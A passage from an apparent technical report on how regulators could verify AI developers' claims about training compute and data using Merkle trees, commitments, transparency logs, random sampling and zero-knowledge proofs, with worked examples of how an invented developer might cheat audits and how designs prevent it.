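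Hashing the two numbers separately is a simple fix that adds almost no overhead. Even without it, a regulator would be better placed than an exchange's customers, each of whom checks only their own balance. A regulator that kept the proofs for any two steps could compare them and find two different splits of the same sum.

To hide the subtotals, the developer can replace the numbers with Pedersen commitments. Each commitment conceals a number, but anyone can add commitments together. For example, the commitments to 2 and 1 combine into a commitment to 3. The verifier can therefore check every sum on the path without seeing the numbers, and the developer reveals only the total at the root. However, the commitments also hide whether a number is negative, because the arithmetic is modular and −3 is indistinguishable from some enormous positive number. The developer therefore has to add range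 proofs, which are zero-knowledge proofs that a hidden number lies between two limits, such as 0 and 2^64. The 1.2×10^19 FLOP of one step just fits into that range. At the root, a range proof could also show that the total lies between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP without revealing the exact figure.

Hidden sums make proofs larger and slower, and researchers needed several attempts to get the details right. *Xiezhi* (2026), a paper on proving that exchanges are solvent, says the first generation of such proofs grew in proportion to the number of records. Falzon and colleagues report that a 2018 correction of Maxwell's scheme still revealed the number of customers, that DAPOL (2020) hid that number but had a flaw in its padding, and that DAPOL+ (2021) fixed the flaw but made proofs longer. Free code for DAPOL+ is on docs.rs as *dapol 0.4.0*.

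*Short Privacy-Preserving Proofs of Liabilities* describes a tree in which each node has many children instead of two, which shortens the proofs again. With 256 children per node, for example, three levels are enough for a million records. According to the paper, its proofs reveal only that the total includes the entry in question.

### Combining many openings

A regulator will rarely open just one record, and the information it learns accumulates. Suppose it opens 1,000 random steps of the invented run in a sum tree with visible subtotals. Together, the proofs reveal the compute of about 98% of all blocks of 2,048 steps. Each block covers an hour and 42 minutes of training, so opening one step in a thousand gives the regulator a fairly detailed picture of the whole run unless the sums are hidden.

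However the tree is designed, the regulator learns from the records it opens. If it opens 1,000 entries of the data manifest, picked at random in proportion to their tokens, about 50 will come from the public collection that makes up 5% of the mix. The standard error on that share is 0.7 percentage points, which is more accurate than the estimates Hayase and colleagues made from tokenizers for the shares of five kinds of source. The developer can reveal less by opening only the fields the regulator needs and by agreeing a maximum number of openings, but fewer openings also weaken the regulator's check.

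Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, propose a way to prove facts about the mix without opening any records. Their method covers fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an existing model with a smaller dataset. Each leaf of their tree is a hash of a training example together with its source, its licence and a fingerprint of the preprocessing. The developer also commits to a set of counters, one for each category of data that a policy restricts. For every pass through the data and every category, it then proves that

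examples used from the category ≤ quota for the category

The proof uses range proofs to show the verifier that the count is within the quota without revealing the count. The developer can also hide which examples it used in a step and prove only that all of them belong to the committed dataset.

Such a proof would support a negative data claim if the quota for unlicensed books were zero. If the quota for the public collection were equivalent to 6%, Alpha could show that it didn't rely too heavily on this source without revealing the collection's true share of 5%.

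This takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to prove that it carried out each training step on those examples. The researchers report 17 to 31 seconds of work per step for texts of 2,048 tokens, when training only a small add-on to the model. Each step of the invented run processes 10^7 tokens in three seconds.

The quotas also depend on labels the developer writes. If Alpha labels a pirated novel as licensed, the novel counts towards the wrong quota and every proof still passes.

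### Valid proofs from a false log

Every design based on Merkle trees has the same weakness. An inclusion proof shows that a record was in the log when the developer filed the root, but not that the record is true. Xu and colleagues state that their system protects the integrity of records but doesn't prove that they were computed correctly. If Alpha understated the tokens in every step by a fifth, every path in its sum tree would still add up.

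Omissions undermine some claims but not others. Alpha can prove that it used a licensed book only if the book is in the tree, so leaving it out would just hurt Alpha's case. But Alpha could train on a pirated book, leave the book out of the tree, and then "prove" that it never used it. An incomplete log also makes it easier to "prove" that a run stayed below a compute threshold. Regulators are likely to care most about these last two kinds of claim, which a Merkle tree alone supports least well.

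Meiklejohn and colleagues accept that their absence proofs are meaningful only if the verifier knows that the developer computed the commitment correctly. To know this, the verifier needs evidence about the training itself, such as a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation from secure hardware of what it ran.

### Near-duplicates

Even with a complete and accurate tree, a developer can't easily prove that it didn't use a particular book. Shen and colleagues consider dependence on exact matches a key drawback of cryptographic methods, since any edit changes the hash. The novelist's file will almost never match the copy in a training set byte for byte. A scan contains errors, a web version has different line breaks, and the developer may have cut the book into pieces. Alpha could train on every sentence of her book and still prove that her file isn't in its tree.

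Shen and colleagues conclude that cryptographic methods may be useful mainly for information with a unique form, such as metadata and timestamps. Most of the step log and the hardware records have such a form, so near-duplicates are a much bigger problem for data claims than for compute claims.

A developer could commit to short overlapping passages instead of whole documents, for example by removing punctuation and capitalization and then hashing every sequence of 50 tokens. A typo would then affect only the 50 or so sequences that contain it, and the rest of the book would still match. But the invented run has about 10^13 such sequences, and their hashes would fill 320 terabytes, eight times as much as the text. Some plagiarism detectors keep only the hashes that satisfy a fixed rule, such as being divisible by 64, so that two copies of a text yield the same selection. That rule would leave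 about 1.6×10^11 hashes, or five terabytes. A novel of 130,000 tokens would have about 2,000 selected passages, and Alpha would have to prove the presence or absence of each.

The regulator would then get a count rather than a yes or no. If three of the 2,000 passages were present, they would probably be quotations from reviews. If 1,900 were present, the dataset would almost certainly contain the book. The regulator would have to choose a threshold between those numbers, and any threshold would still miss a translation.

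## Public logs and private filings as places to register a commitment

An inclusion proof for a training step is useful evidence only if someone outside the company already held the Merkle root when the regulator asked about that step. If Alpha keeps the root only in its own files and the regulator asks about step 412,307 two years later, Alpha can rewrite the log entry for that step, rebuild the Merkle tree in seconds and produce a valid inclusion proof against the new root.

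If Alpha registers the root only when the run ends, it will have had 35 days to edit the log. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes that developers register commitments before and during training. The developer first publishes one hash covering the training procedure, the dataset and the model's starting parameters. At every step, it publishes the roots of selected intermediate results and links them in a chain, so that changing one step would change every later link. An auditor signs the end of the chain before the developer learns which entries it will have to open.

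Most claims don't need a commitment every three seconds. If Alpha registered a root every hour, the invented run would produce about 834 roots, each covering 1,200 steps. Alpha could still write false lines from the start, but it would have at most an hour to change a line after writing it.

### How a public log works

A transparency log is a list that anyone can read and whose operator is supposed to add entries but never change or remove them. Certificate Transparency uses such logs to record website certificates, which are issued by companies called certificate authorities. After hackers broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar, in 2011, Google created the system so that site owners could see every certificate issued for their sites. Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software, keeps a similar log for programs, and Meiklejohn and colleagues have adapted it for AI models.

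To file a root through Sigstore, Alpha would log in with an approved provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore would then issue a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties Alpha's identity to a new signing key. Alpha would sign the root and send it with the certificate to Sigstore's log, Rekor. Alpha would never use the key again, so it would not have to guard the key for years.

Alpha then needs a receipt. In Certificate Transparency, the operator returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the entry within a fixed period. Laurie and colleagues set no maximum for this period and warn that an entry may be unavailable to auditors for up to twice as long, because the operator may also serve a slightly old version of the log. With a 24-hour period, that would be two days. The newer version of Rekor, described in Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, takes a few seconds and returns an inclusion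 proof instead of a promise. A separate timestamp authority signs the time.

The operator arranges all the entries in its own Merkle tree, in which Alpha's root is one leaf. It periodically signs the root of this larger tree together with the time and the number of entries, which produces a signed tree head. Whenever the log grows, the operator can give a consistency proof, which shows that the new tree contains the old one unchanged.

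Suppose a log uses the two-digit toy hash and has three entries, 17, 42 and 88. The first two combine to 45, which combines with 88 to give the tree head, 51. When the operator adds a fourth entry, 05, the head becomes 28. The consistency proof consists of 45, 88 and 05. The verifier combines 45 with 88 to get the old head, 51. It then combines 88 with 05 to get 99, and 45 with 99 to get the new head, 28.

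Suppose the operator secretly changed the second entry from 42 to 43 while adding the fourth. The first pair would combine to 52 and the new head would be 49. The verifier would reject the proof because 45 gives only the old head and 52 gives only the new one. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

Outsiders called monitors regularly download the latest tree head and all new entries, and check that the entries produce that head. They also look for entries that shouldn't be there. Alpha would watch for roots someone else filed in its name, and the regulator would watch for a second root filed for the same run.

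### Logs that show different histories to different people

A log operator can defeat consistency proofs by keeping two trees. It could show the regulator a tree containing Alpha's original root and show a court a tree containing a replacement. Each tree would pass its consistency proofs, so neither party would notice anything wrong until they compared tree heads. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

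If the regulator and the court compared their tree heads, they would find two signed heads for the same number of entries but with different roots, and the operator couldn't plausibly deny its own signatures. Engineers call this exchange of tree heads "gossip", but Laurie and colleagues leave open how to organise it. Alternatively, independent witnesses could sign each head after checking that it is consistent with the last one they signed. Sigstore announced that it would build witnessing into Rekor. Alpha could also file every root in two logs with different operators, much as browsers can require receipts from several logs for one certificate.

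Split views should be easier to catch in a log for training runs than in one for the whole web. If 100 developers each filed a root every hour for a year, the log would have 876,000 entries. At 500 bytes each, they would fill less than half a gigabyte, so universities, newspapers and rival developers could keep full copies.

But a log for training runs would have to remain checkable for much longer. Sigstore periodically freezes its log and opens a new one, and advises users to store the inclusion proof they receive on filing. Signatories to the EU's code of practice keep their documentation for ten years. Somebody would have to preserve the final tree head of each frozen log for at least that long, or there would be nothing to check Alpha's stored proof against.

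### Filing privately with the regulator

Alpha could instead send each root to the regulator. The regulator would record the root, the time, the developer and an identifier for the run, then sign the record and return it to Alpha as a receipt. Nobody else would know that Alpha had filed anything.

If the regulator lost its copy or denied receiving it, Alpha could produce the receipt, and anyone with the regulator's public key could check the signature. But the regulator might accept the root and never send a receipt, so Alpha should treat any filing without a receipt as failed and resend it by a method that leaves independent evidence, such as registered mail.

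The date is harder to protect, because the regulator writes it. A regulator that wanted to rescue a favoured company could sign a receipt today with last year's date, and an outsider could not tell. To prevent this, the law could require a timestamp from an independent authority, which signs a hash of the receipt together with the current time and learns nothing about the content. EU courts presume that the date on a timestamp from a "qualified" provider is accurate. The regulator could also include the hash of the previous receipt in each new one. To insert a backdated receipt, it would then have to reissue all the later ones, and other developers would already hold the originals.

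The developer can cheat by filing several roots and choosing between them later. Suppose Alpha files one root for the true step log and another for a version with a fifth fewer tokens, which would put the run below the EU's threshold. If there is a dispute over the threshold, Alpha opens the second. If a customer later sues, claiming the model was trained on less data than advertised, Alpha opens the first. Nobody can tell from the roots that they describe the same run. Even two exact copies of one log have different roots if Alpha uses fresh salts for each.

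A rule can prevent this more easily than cryptography can. Each filing should name the run and period it covers, and the regulator should accept only one root for each run and period. If Alpha discovers a mistake, it can file a correction that refers to the first root, but it must keep the first version and open it on request. The rule works only if the regulator sees all the filings. A developer that filed one root in Brussels and another in Sacramento could still choose between them unless the two agencies compared filings.

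A public log lets everyone see duplicates, at least when the developer files them under the same name. Finding them may still take work, since Sigstore has removed the search index from Rekor, its public log, and monitors have to read through the entries.

### What an entry reveals even when its content is secret

Each public entry shows who filed it and when, and a series of entries shows how often the company files. If Alpha files hourly while it is training, a rival can see the day the run starts, every long interruption and the day it ends. Two series at once mean two runs. A series that stops after a week probably means the run failed, and one that stops after five weeks suggests a new model is coming.

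The rival can also estimate the compute total, which Alpha may have tried to keep secret. The 834 hourly entries cover three million seconds of training. If the rival knows from construction permits or press reports that Alpha's cluster has 10,000 H100s, it can assume they ran at the typical 20% to 60% of peak speed and get a total between 6×10^24 and 1.8×10^25 FLOP, or the exact figure if it assumes 40%.

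Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the public part of their scheme would let outsiders infer only the model's number of layers and approximate scale, both of which they consider already known to regulators. This seems too optimistic if the developer publishes the chain during training, because a rival could then time every step and would notice when the developer changed the batch size or the length of the texts.

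### The precedent of internal host names

Certificate Transparency has already caused leaks of this kind. A certificate lists the names of the servers it covers, and companies often name internal servers after the projects they host. In *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, Roberts and Levin (2019) searched the names in nearly all the certificates collected by May 2019. They found that the television company Discovery had obtained a certificate for a server with "samsungtv" in its name eight months before it released an app for Samsung televisions. Another set of names exposed over 4,000 customers of a Microsoft security service.

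Roberts and Levin also charted the growth of seven websites that obtained a separate certificate for each user. They counted the new usernames by date, and a prospective competitor could have done the same. Logging a commitment instead of the name would have hidden the television project and the customers. But Roberts and Levin point out that the timing of certificates might still leak information, and a public list of Merkle roots would have the same weakness.

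Companies asked for a way to hide the names, and Stradling and Messeri (2017) described three in *Certificate Transparency*. A site can use a wildcard certificate, which covers every name of the form `*.example.com`. A certificate authority can log one certificate for an intermediate authority that may issue only for example.com, and leave the individual certificates out of the log. Or it can replace the private part of each name with a hash. Stradling and Messeri warned that outsiders could still guess predictable names, and that anyone who found the full certificate could log it and undo the redaction. Their draft expired in July 2017 without becoming a standard.

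By then, the certificate authority Symantec had tried redaction on its own. Google had caught it issuing unauthorised certificates for google.com and 75 other domains, and required it to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. Symantec let customers log only part of a domain name, and Google's Chrome browser rejected the resulting certificates. According to Ayer's *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate*, visitors to a Chase Bank rewards site saw a security warning.

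Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* still rules out any method of hiding names in publicly trusted certificates, because attackers and dishonest certificate authorities could use it too. Some customers of DigiCert, another certificate authority, used to keep certificates out of the logs and accept browser warnings. Chrome's rules ended that option in June 2026, and DigiCert now tells customers who need to keep names secret to use private certificates, which browsers don't trust by default.

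The case for secrecy is stronger for training records than for certificates. A site's owner has to read the names in the log to notice a fraudulent certificate, so hiding them defeats much of the log's purpose. Alpha's step log doesn't have to be public for people to confirm that Alpha committed to it. But hiding the content still leaves the number of entries visible. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction*, a summary of the arguments about redaction, includes a complaint that logs could show how many devices a manufacturer had shipped, and the reply that redaction wouldn't change the number of certificates.

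### Combined and pseudonymous filings

Alpha could hide the number and timing of its runs by filing publicly once a quarter. It would build a tree from the roots of all its runs and publish only the top, even in a quarter without any training. But a 35-day run could begin and end between two filings, which would give Alpha weeks to rewrite the log. It would be better to file every hour all year, using a random number whenever nothing is running. Rivals couldn't tell the 834 real roots from the 7,926 random numbers, and the regulator could ask Alpha to prove that any of the random numbers was a dummy.

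Alpha could also file publicly under a pseudonym that only the regulator can link to it. The pseudonym would probably not protect Alpha for long, because few companies train models of this size. If "Developer 7F3A" files hourly for 35 days and Alpha releases a model two months later, rivals will connect the two and can then look up all of Alpha's earlier runs. A new pseudonym for each run would limit the damage, but then only the regulator could notice that Alpha had filed two roots for the same run. Each entry should also contain a salted hash of the developer's real name. Otherwise a court would have to rely on the regulator's list of pseudonyms to establish who filed it.

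Third, developers could file privately and the regulator could publish a combined root. Every evening, the regulator would build a tree from the day's filings, publish its root in a public log or an official gazette, and send each developer an inclusion proof. The regulator could not later backdate a filing, because the filing would be missing from the root it had already published. If it left Alpha out, Alpha would notice the same evening. With enough dummy entries, the published root wouldn't reveal how many developers had filed.

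| Arrangement | What a rival can see | What the public can check | What a court can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public entries in the developer's name | When runs start and end, and how many there are | When the developer filed, and that the entries are unchanged | The same, without help from the regulator |
| Private filing with a receipt | Nothing | Nothing | That the regulator signed for this root, but not the date unless there is an independent timestamp |
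| One public root per quarter | That the developer filed | That it filed every quarter | That the record existed by the end of the quarter |
| Public entries under a pseudonym | The timing of somebody's runs, and probably whose they are after a release | That the entries are unchanged | Whose entry it is, once someone opens the hash of the name |
| Private filings under a published combined root | Nothing about any one developer | That the regulator published a root every day and hasn't changed it | That the record existed on that day |

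The combined root gives the best balance of secrecy and evidence, and it requires almost nothing of the regulator. Its main weakness is that the regulator and a developer could conspire to put two roots for the same run into one day's tree and later show a court only the convenient one. The regulator could rule this out with the kind of tree that Meiklejohn and colleagues use for absence proofs, in which each item has only one possible place. If the developer's name and the run's identifier determined that place, the tree couldn't hold a second root under the same identifier. Alpha could still register the same run under two identifiers, so the regulator would have to tie each identifier to something Alpha can't duplicate, such as a reserved block of time on a particular cluster.

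## Who chooses which records are opened

Once Alpha has registered a Merkle root for its run, the regulator can detect any later change to the step log. But the regulator won't read all million lines, so someone has to choose which lines Alpha opens. If Alpha chooses, the opened lines prove very little, even if they are all authentic.

### Authentic records picked by the developer

Suppose Alpha wants the example run to appear to have stayed under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it writes zero compute in some lines of the log before registering the root. The run is 2×10^24 FLOP over the threshold and each line accounts for 1.2×10^19 FLOP, so Alpha has to falsify 166,667 lines, a sixth of the log. It then offers to open 300 lines, all picked from the 833,333 true ones. Every inclusion proof is valid and every opened line describes a step that happened, but because Alpha chose the lines,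 the regulator learns only that the log contains at least 300 true ones.

Hand-picking records is a problem even for an honest developer, because its sample looks the same as a dishonest developer's. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) discuss this problem in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, for organisations that keep AI benchmarks secret to prevent training on the questions but disclose a few items to show their quality. Nobody else can tell whether a sample the organisation draws itself is random, and if a single outside auditor draws it, everyone has to trust that auditor.

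If the regulator picks freely, Alpha has reason to worry instead. An official could ask for the lines that reveal most about the training settings, or could tell a favoured company in advance which lines will be checked, so that it can make sure those lines show no problems. A random draw that neither side controls protects both.

### Committing before the draw

The draw works only if the steps come in this order:

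1. Alpha registers the root, the number of lines in the log and the number it will open.
2. Registration closes, and Alpha can no longer replace or withdraw the root.
3. A random value appears that neither side could predict or influence.
4. Both sides compute from this value and the root which lines Alpha must open.
5. Alpha opens them, and the regulator treats any missing line as false.

Karamuk and colleagues take the random value from drand, a public randomness beacon that publishes a new value every three seconds. A group of independent organisations runs drand, and a minimum number of them must together produce the digital signature that each value comes from. Only one valid signature exists for each round. Unless enough organisations collude, none of them can predict the value or choose between alternatives.

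The toy log has four records and a root of 28. If the next beacon value is 61, the two-digit hash of 28 and 61 is 11, the last two digits of 3×28 + 7×61 = 511. Dividing 11 by 4 leaves 3, so Alpha opens the record in position 3, counting from zero, which is record 4. To pick more records, both sides hash the result again with a counter.

The rules also have to fix the beacon round in advance, or Alpha could search past rounds for a convenient value. In Karamuk and colleagues' system, the data holder sends its commitment to several independent servers and names the beacon's current round. Every server then uses the value from two rounds later and rejects a commitment that arrives too late. Without this rule, a short network delay could give two servers different draws for the same data. In tests with three servers, all 807 accepted submissions used the correct round. A regulator that publishes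 a combined root every evening could use a simpler rule, such as always taking the first beacon value after midnight.

The two sides could also make the draw without a beacon. Each would choose a random number, file its hash, and then reveal the number, and the sum of the two numbers would determine the draw. But whoever reveals last learns the result before the other side and can refuse to continue, so a refusal by Alpha would have to count as a failed check. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on verifying the output of outsourced language models, points out that a court would also need signed evidence of the exchange.

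### Retrying until the draw is kind

Deriving the selection from the Merkle root alone would let Alpha influence which records are opened, even though a hash looks random. (Some replay schemes, such as the one in *Training Witnesses* (2026), pick what to check with a hash that covers the developer's own committed record.) Alpha could compute the selection before it registers anything. If it disliked the result, it could change one salt, recompute the 21 hashes from that line up to the root, and get a new selection.

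If the regulator opens 17 lines and a sixth of the lines in the log are false, each attempt has a 4.5% chance of missing every false line. Alpha therefore needs about 22 attempts on average, which take half a millisecond at a million hashes per second. If the regulator opened 300 lines, Alpha would need about 6×10^23 attempts, too many to be feasible. But if only 1% of the lines were false, Alpha would need about 20 attempts even with 300 openings.

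A public seed that appears after registration stops this private search, because Alpha can't work out the selection while it can still change the root. It could still register several roots for the same log, wait for the beacon, and present only the one with the kindest draw. If P is the chance that one draw catches a false line, the chance that at least one of g draws misses them all is

1 − P^g

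Karamuk and colleagues consider 1,000 items, ten of them bad, with 100 opened at random. A single draw misses all ten bad items 35% of the time, but a holder who can secretly make five attempts escapes detection 88% of the time. In the invented run, where 1% of lines are false and 300 are opened, trying five roots would raise Alpha's chance of escaping from 5% to 22%, and trying 14 would raise it to just over 50%.

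The rule of one root per run stops Alpha from choosing between logs in a dispute and from choosing between draws. The servers that Karamuk and colleagues use enforce a similar rule by refusing a second commitment under the same name. The person relying on the audit has to fix that name beforehand, because a data holder can freely create new ones. The regulator therefore has to control the run's identifier.

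Alpha might also abandon a commitment after an unlucky draw. The beacon is public, so Alpha knows which lines it has to open as soon as anyone else does. If the regulator learned of a commitment only when Alpha forwarded the receipts, Alpha could blame a server failure and start again under another name. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the checker ask the servers directly what they registered. Any commitment registered under the agreed name counts, and the audit fails if Alpha can't complete it, so an honest company can fail because of a real server failure. If Alpha files directly with the regulator, the problem mostly disappears because the regulator already has the root.

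### How many openings are enough

If a share f of the lines is false, each random opening has a chance of 1 − f of hitting a true one. The chance that k openings catch at least one false line is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

For a small f, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/f openings. The formula allows the draw to pick the same line twice, which matters only when the regulator opens a large part of the log. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced fine-tuning, uses the exact version without repeats. For N lines of which m are false, it is

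1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If only one line is false, this comes to k/N.

| False lines in a log of a million | Openings for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that 300 openings find one |
|---|---|---|
| 166,667 | 17 | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | About 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | About 3,000 | 26% |
| 100 | About 29,500 | 3% |
| 1 | 950,000 | 0.03% |

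In the upper rows, the length of the log hardly affects how many lines need to be opened. If a sixth of the lines were false, opening 17 would be enough even for a log of a billion lines.

The regulator doesn't know the true total, so it has to work out from the sample how large that total could be. If 17 random lines all prove true, it can be 95% confident that the true total, including any compute left out by zeroed lines, is at most about 1.2 times the reported one. After 300 true lines, the limit is about 1.01 times. A developer that reports 5×10^24 FLOP therefore needs to open only a handful of lines to show that it was under the EU's threshold, while one that reports 9.9×10^24 needs to open about 300.

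Sampling works well for checking totals, because a developer has to falsify many lines to change a total by much, but it works badly for finding rare items. To have a 95% chance of finding one forbidden batch among a million, the regulator would have to open 950,000. A pirated novel of 130,000 tokens, cut into texts of 2,048 tokens and scattered through the training data, would appear in at most 64 batches. The regulator would have to open about 46,000 batches to have a 95% chance of including one of those, and would then have to search 4.6×10^11 tokens for the novel's text. The regulator would do better to search the whole dataset or follow up a tip.

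### Recognising a false record

These figures assume that the regulator recognises every false line it checks. If it recognises each one only with probability q, the chance of catching Alpha falls to 1 − (1 − fq)^k. With a sixth of the lines false and a one-in-ten chance of recognising each, the regulator needs 179 openings instead of 17. If the false lines are indistinguishable from true ones, more openings will not help.

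A line with zero compute is easy to spot, so Alpha would do better to understate the tokens in every line by a fifth. The first line the regulator opened would then be false, but it would look ordinary. To expose it, the regulator would need the batch so it could count the tokens. If Alpha had also removed a fifth of the texts from the recorded batch, the regulator would have to rerun the step and compare the result.

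Sampling can't detect omissions either, because every remaining line would still be true if Alpha left 166,667 lines out of the log. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows the quality of the items in the committed set but not that the set is complete. They note that election auditors check completeness separately.

Training steps are easier to audit than ballots in one way, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) simulated a developer that joined the beginning of one training run to the end of another. The parameters changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the data the developer claimed to have just used. A regulator with the checkpoints could therefore find a large gap without sampling any lines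 from the training log, but would learn nothing about undeclared runs.

### What the openings reveal

Opening records at random also exposes a random sample of the developer's secrets. Even 300 manifest entries, drawn in proportion to their tokens, roughly reveal the training mix. With that sample, the standard error on the public collection's 5% share is 1.3 percentage points, so the regulator could place the share between about 2.5% and 7.5%. With 1,000 entries, the standard error is 0.7 points.

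The regulator also learns the names of most of the important sources. The formula for detecting false lines applies to sources too, so any source with at least 1% of the tokens has at least a 95% chance of appearing among the 300 entries.

Opening whole batches reveals far more. A batch of 10^7 tokens contains about 4,900 texts of 2,048 tokens. If Alpha shuffles its data well, the regulator can estimate the public collection's share from one batch to within about 0.3 percentage points, which is more precise than an estimate from 300 manifest entries. With 300 batches, which contain only 0.03% of the training tokens, the error falls to about 0.02 points. These batches would be less than three hours of training apart on average, so the regulator could also see how Alpha changed the mix during the run.

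If each field has its own salt, Alpha could open only the token count in each line. The regulator would then learn almost nothing about the mix, but it would also have little chance of recognising a false count, because the details that would expose a lie are often the ones Alpha most wants to hide. The regulator can limit how much Alpha discloses by asking for only as many openings as it needs to check the claim, so it has no good reason to ask for 300 if 17 are enough.

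### Strata, targeted requests and substitutes

The regulator can get more from each opening by dividing the log into parts, or strata, and drawing from each. Dividing a run into equal stretches of time reveals no extra secrets and never lowers the chance of catching a false line. It raises that chance a great deal when the false lines are close together. If Alpha had zeroed one unbroken stretch of 166,667 steps, one random opening in each twelfth of the run would be certain to hit it, because the stretch would cover at least one whole twelfth.

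Strata based on sources require even fewer openings but reveal more. Suppose a manifest has a million entries, 10,000 of them books, and Alpha claims to have licensed every book. If a tenth of the books are pirated, the regulator needs about 3,000 openings across the whole manifest but only 29 among the books. But the regulator must know how many entries each stratum contains, which may reveal part of Alpha's data mix. The regulator also relies on Alpha's labels, so a pirated novel filed under "web pages" would never be drawn as a book.

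A targeted request is the best way to find a rare item. If an employee reports that step 412,307 used a forbidden batch, the regulator needs to open one line instead of 950,000. The result doesn't tell it much about the other steps, because it didn't choose the line at random. A regulator could also use targeted requests to look for trade secrets, so it should have to state its grounds, as EU law already requires for formal requests. Stating them would normally warn Alpha what to hide. Once Alpha has registered the root, however, it can refuse to open the line but can't rewrite it.

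Developers may want the right to replace a selected record with another, for example because it contains a customer's confidential data. This right is dangerous if they can use it after the draw. With 17 openings and a sixth of the lines false, Alpha would normally escape detection 4.5% of the time. If it could swap one selected line for a true line of its choice, it would escape 20% of the time, and with three swaps, 69%. The regulator would then need 45 openings to have a 95% chance of catching Alpha despite the three swaps.

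A safer rule would let Alpha mark at most 1% of its lines as too sensitive to open, and only when it registered the root. Alpha could hide false lines among them, but 1% of the invented run is 1.2×10^23 FLOP, far too little to bring the run under the threshold.

### Who sees the opened records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes sampling both hardware and records. Each AI chip would save a hash of the model parameters in its memory at random moments. Inspectors would pick chips at random from a list of chips, so they wouldn't depend on what the developer had declared. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that a regulator would need about 770 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run that used at least twice a limit of 9.9×10^24 FLOP. Only parameters saved after a run passes the limit are incriminating, so the invented run,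 at 1.2 times the EU's threshold, would have a better chance of escaping detection.

For each hash found on a chip, the developer would file hashes of the matching training data, settings and checkpoints. The regulator would then choose which parts to check. The developer would load those parts into a neutral cluster of computers with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The cluster would confirm that the parts matched the hashes, rerun the chosen steps and report pass or fail. It could also test whether the run followed the rules, so the regulator would not need to see the data.

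Choi and colleagues tested how a regulator might decide which parts of a training run to repeat. Their verifier runs quick checks on every stretch between two checkpoints, using about 1% of the data and about 1.3% of the original training compute. It then repeats the training for stretches that look suspicious and for some chosen at random, because if a developer added undisclosed data everywhere, no stretch would look unusual. In experiments with a small GPT-2 model, they could detect an addition of 5% undisclosed computer code in a single stretch, because the parameters changed more than usual and retraining gave a different result. They say their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches and can't yet detect copyright violations.

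This verifier receives the training data, parameters and code, and Choi and colleagues assume it keeps them secure. They leave confidentiality to later work, but suggest an isolated cluster like Shavit's, or a Merkle tree that would let the developer reveal only the data needed.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about requiring commitment before the draw. A company hires a provider to fine-tune a model, and the provider posts Merkle roots for the finished model and its checkpoints on a blockchain. The roots and a public random value that appears afterwards determine which training intervals a committee reruns. For a run of a million steps, *OVIG* suggests checking 25 of 500 intervals, each 2,000 steps long. The draw would include at least one false interval about 99% of the time if a sixth of the intervals were false, but only 5% of the time if just one were.

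The provider also pays a deposit, which it can lose if it fails the check. In Su and colleagues' example, the deposit is $493 if 25 intervals are checked and $2,436 if only five are. Similarly, if a regulator has a 5% chance of detecting a false claim, the fine has to exceed 19 times the developer's gain to make lying unprofitable, whereas with a 95% chance it only has to exceed a nineteenth of the gain.

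Su and colleagues do not keep data private during audits or disputes. For every interval it reruns, the committee needs the training data and the model's parameters at the start and end. In their setting, the customer has already published its dataset and starting model, so it has less to keep secret. Alpha would give the committee 5×10^11 tokens, 5% of its training data, and up to 50 copies of its model from various stages of training. With Shavit's neutral cluster, the regulator could check the same intervals and receive only the verdict. Alpha and the regulator would first have to agree on a cluster they both trust, with hardware similar enough to Alpha's to reproduce its training steps.

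## Zero-knowledge proofs and replay checks of a training run

A neutral cluster would hide Alpha's data from the regulator, but the data and the model would still have to leave Alpha's premises. A zero-knowledge proof could let Alpha keep both on site. It proves that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data, so Alpha could run the check on its own machines and send the regulator only the result and the proof.

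### Proving that a hidden total exceeds 10^25

If compute is counted in whole units of 10^23 FLOP, the EU's threshold is 100 and the invented run's total is 120. To prove that it exceeds the threshold, Alpha has to show that its total is at least 101. If Alpha has filed the total as a Pedersen commitment, which allows arithmetic on the hidden number, the regulator can subtract 101 to get a commitment to the difference. The difference is 19, but the regulator can't see it. Alpha then only has to prove that the difference isn't negative.

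It can do this with binary digits. In seven digits, 19 is 0010011, which stands for 16 + 2 + 1.

1. Alpha commits to each of the seven digits separately.
2. For each digit b, it proves that b × (b − 1) = 0. Only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation.
3. The regulator multiplies the commitments by 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 and adds them.
4. Alpha proves that this sum and the regulator's difference are commitments to the same number.

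The small proofs in items 2 and 4 work by challenge and response. Alpha answers a random question that it could answer reliably only if the equation held, and random numbers in the answer mask the digits.

If the total were only 80 units, the difference would be −21. The arithmetic wraps round at a prime number, so with a prime of 10,007, for example, −21 would become 9,986. Seven binary digits can't represent anything above 127, so Alpha would be unable to complete item 4.

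The number of digits reveals a little about the total, because seven digits also prove that it is at most 228 units, or 2.28×10^25 FLOP. With more digits and a larger prime, this upper limit would be too high to be informative. To prove that a run stayed within the threshold, Alpha would apply the same method to 100 minus the total. An ordinary computer can produce either proof in well under a second.

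### True statements about false records

A range proof, like an inclusion proof, can be valid even if the record is false. To rule that out, Alpha would have to prove that the committed log describes training that took place. This is far harder because the proof has to cover 1.2×10^25 operations instead of one subtraction.

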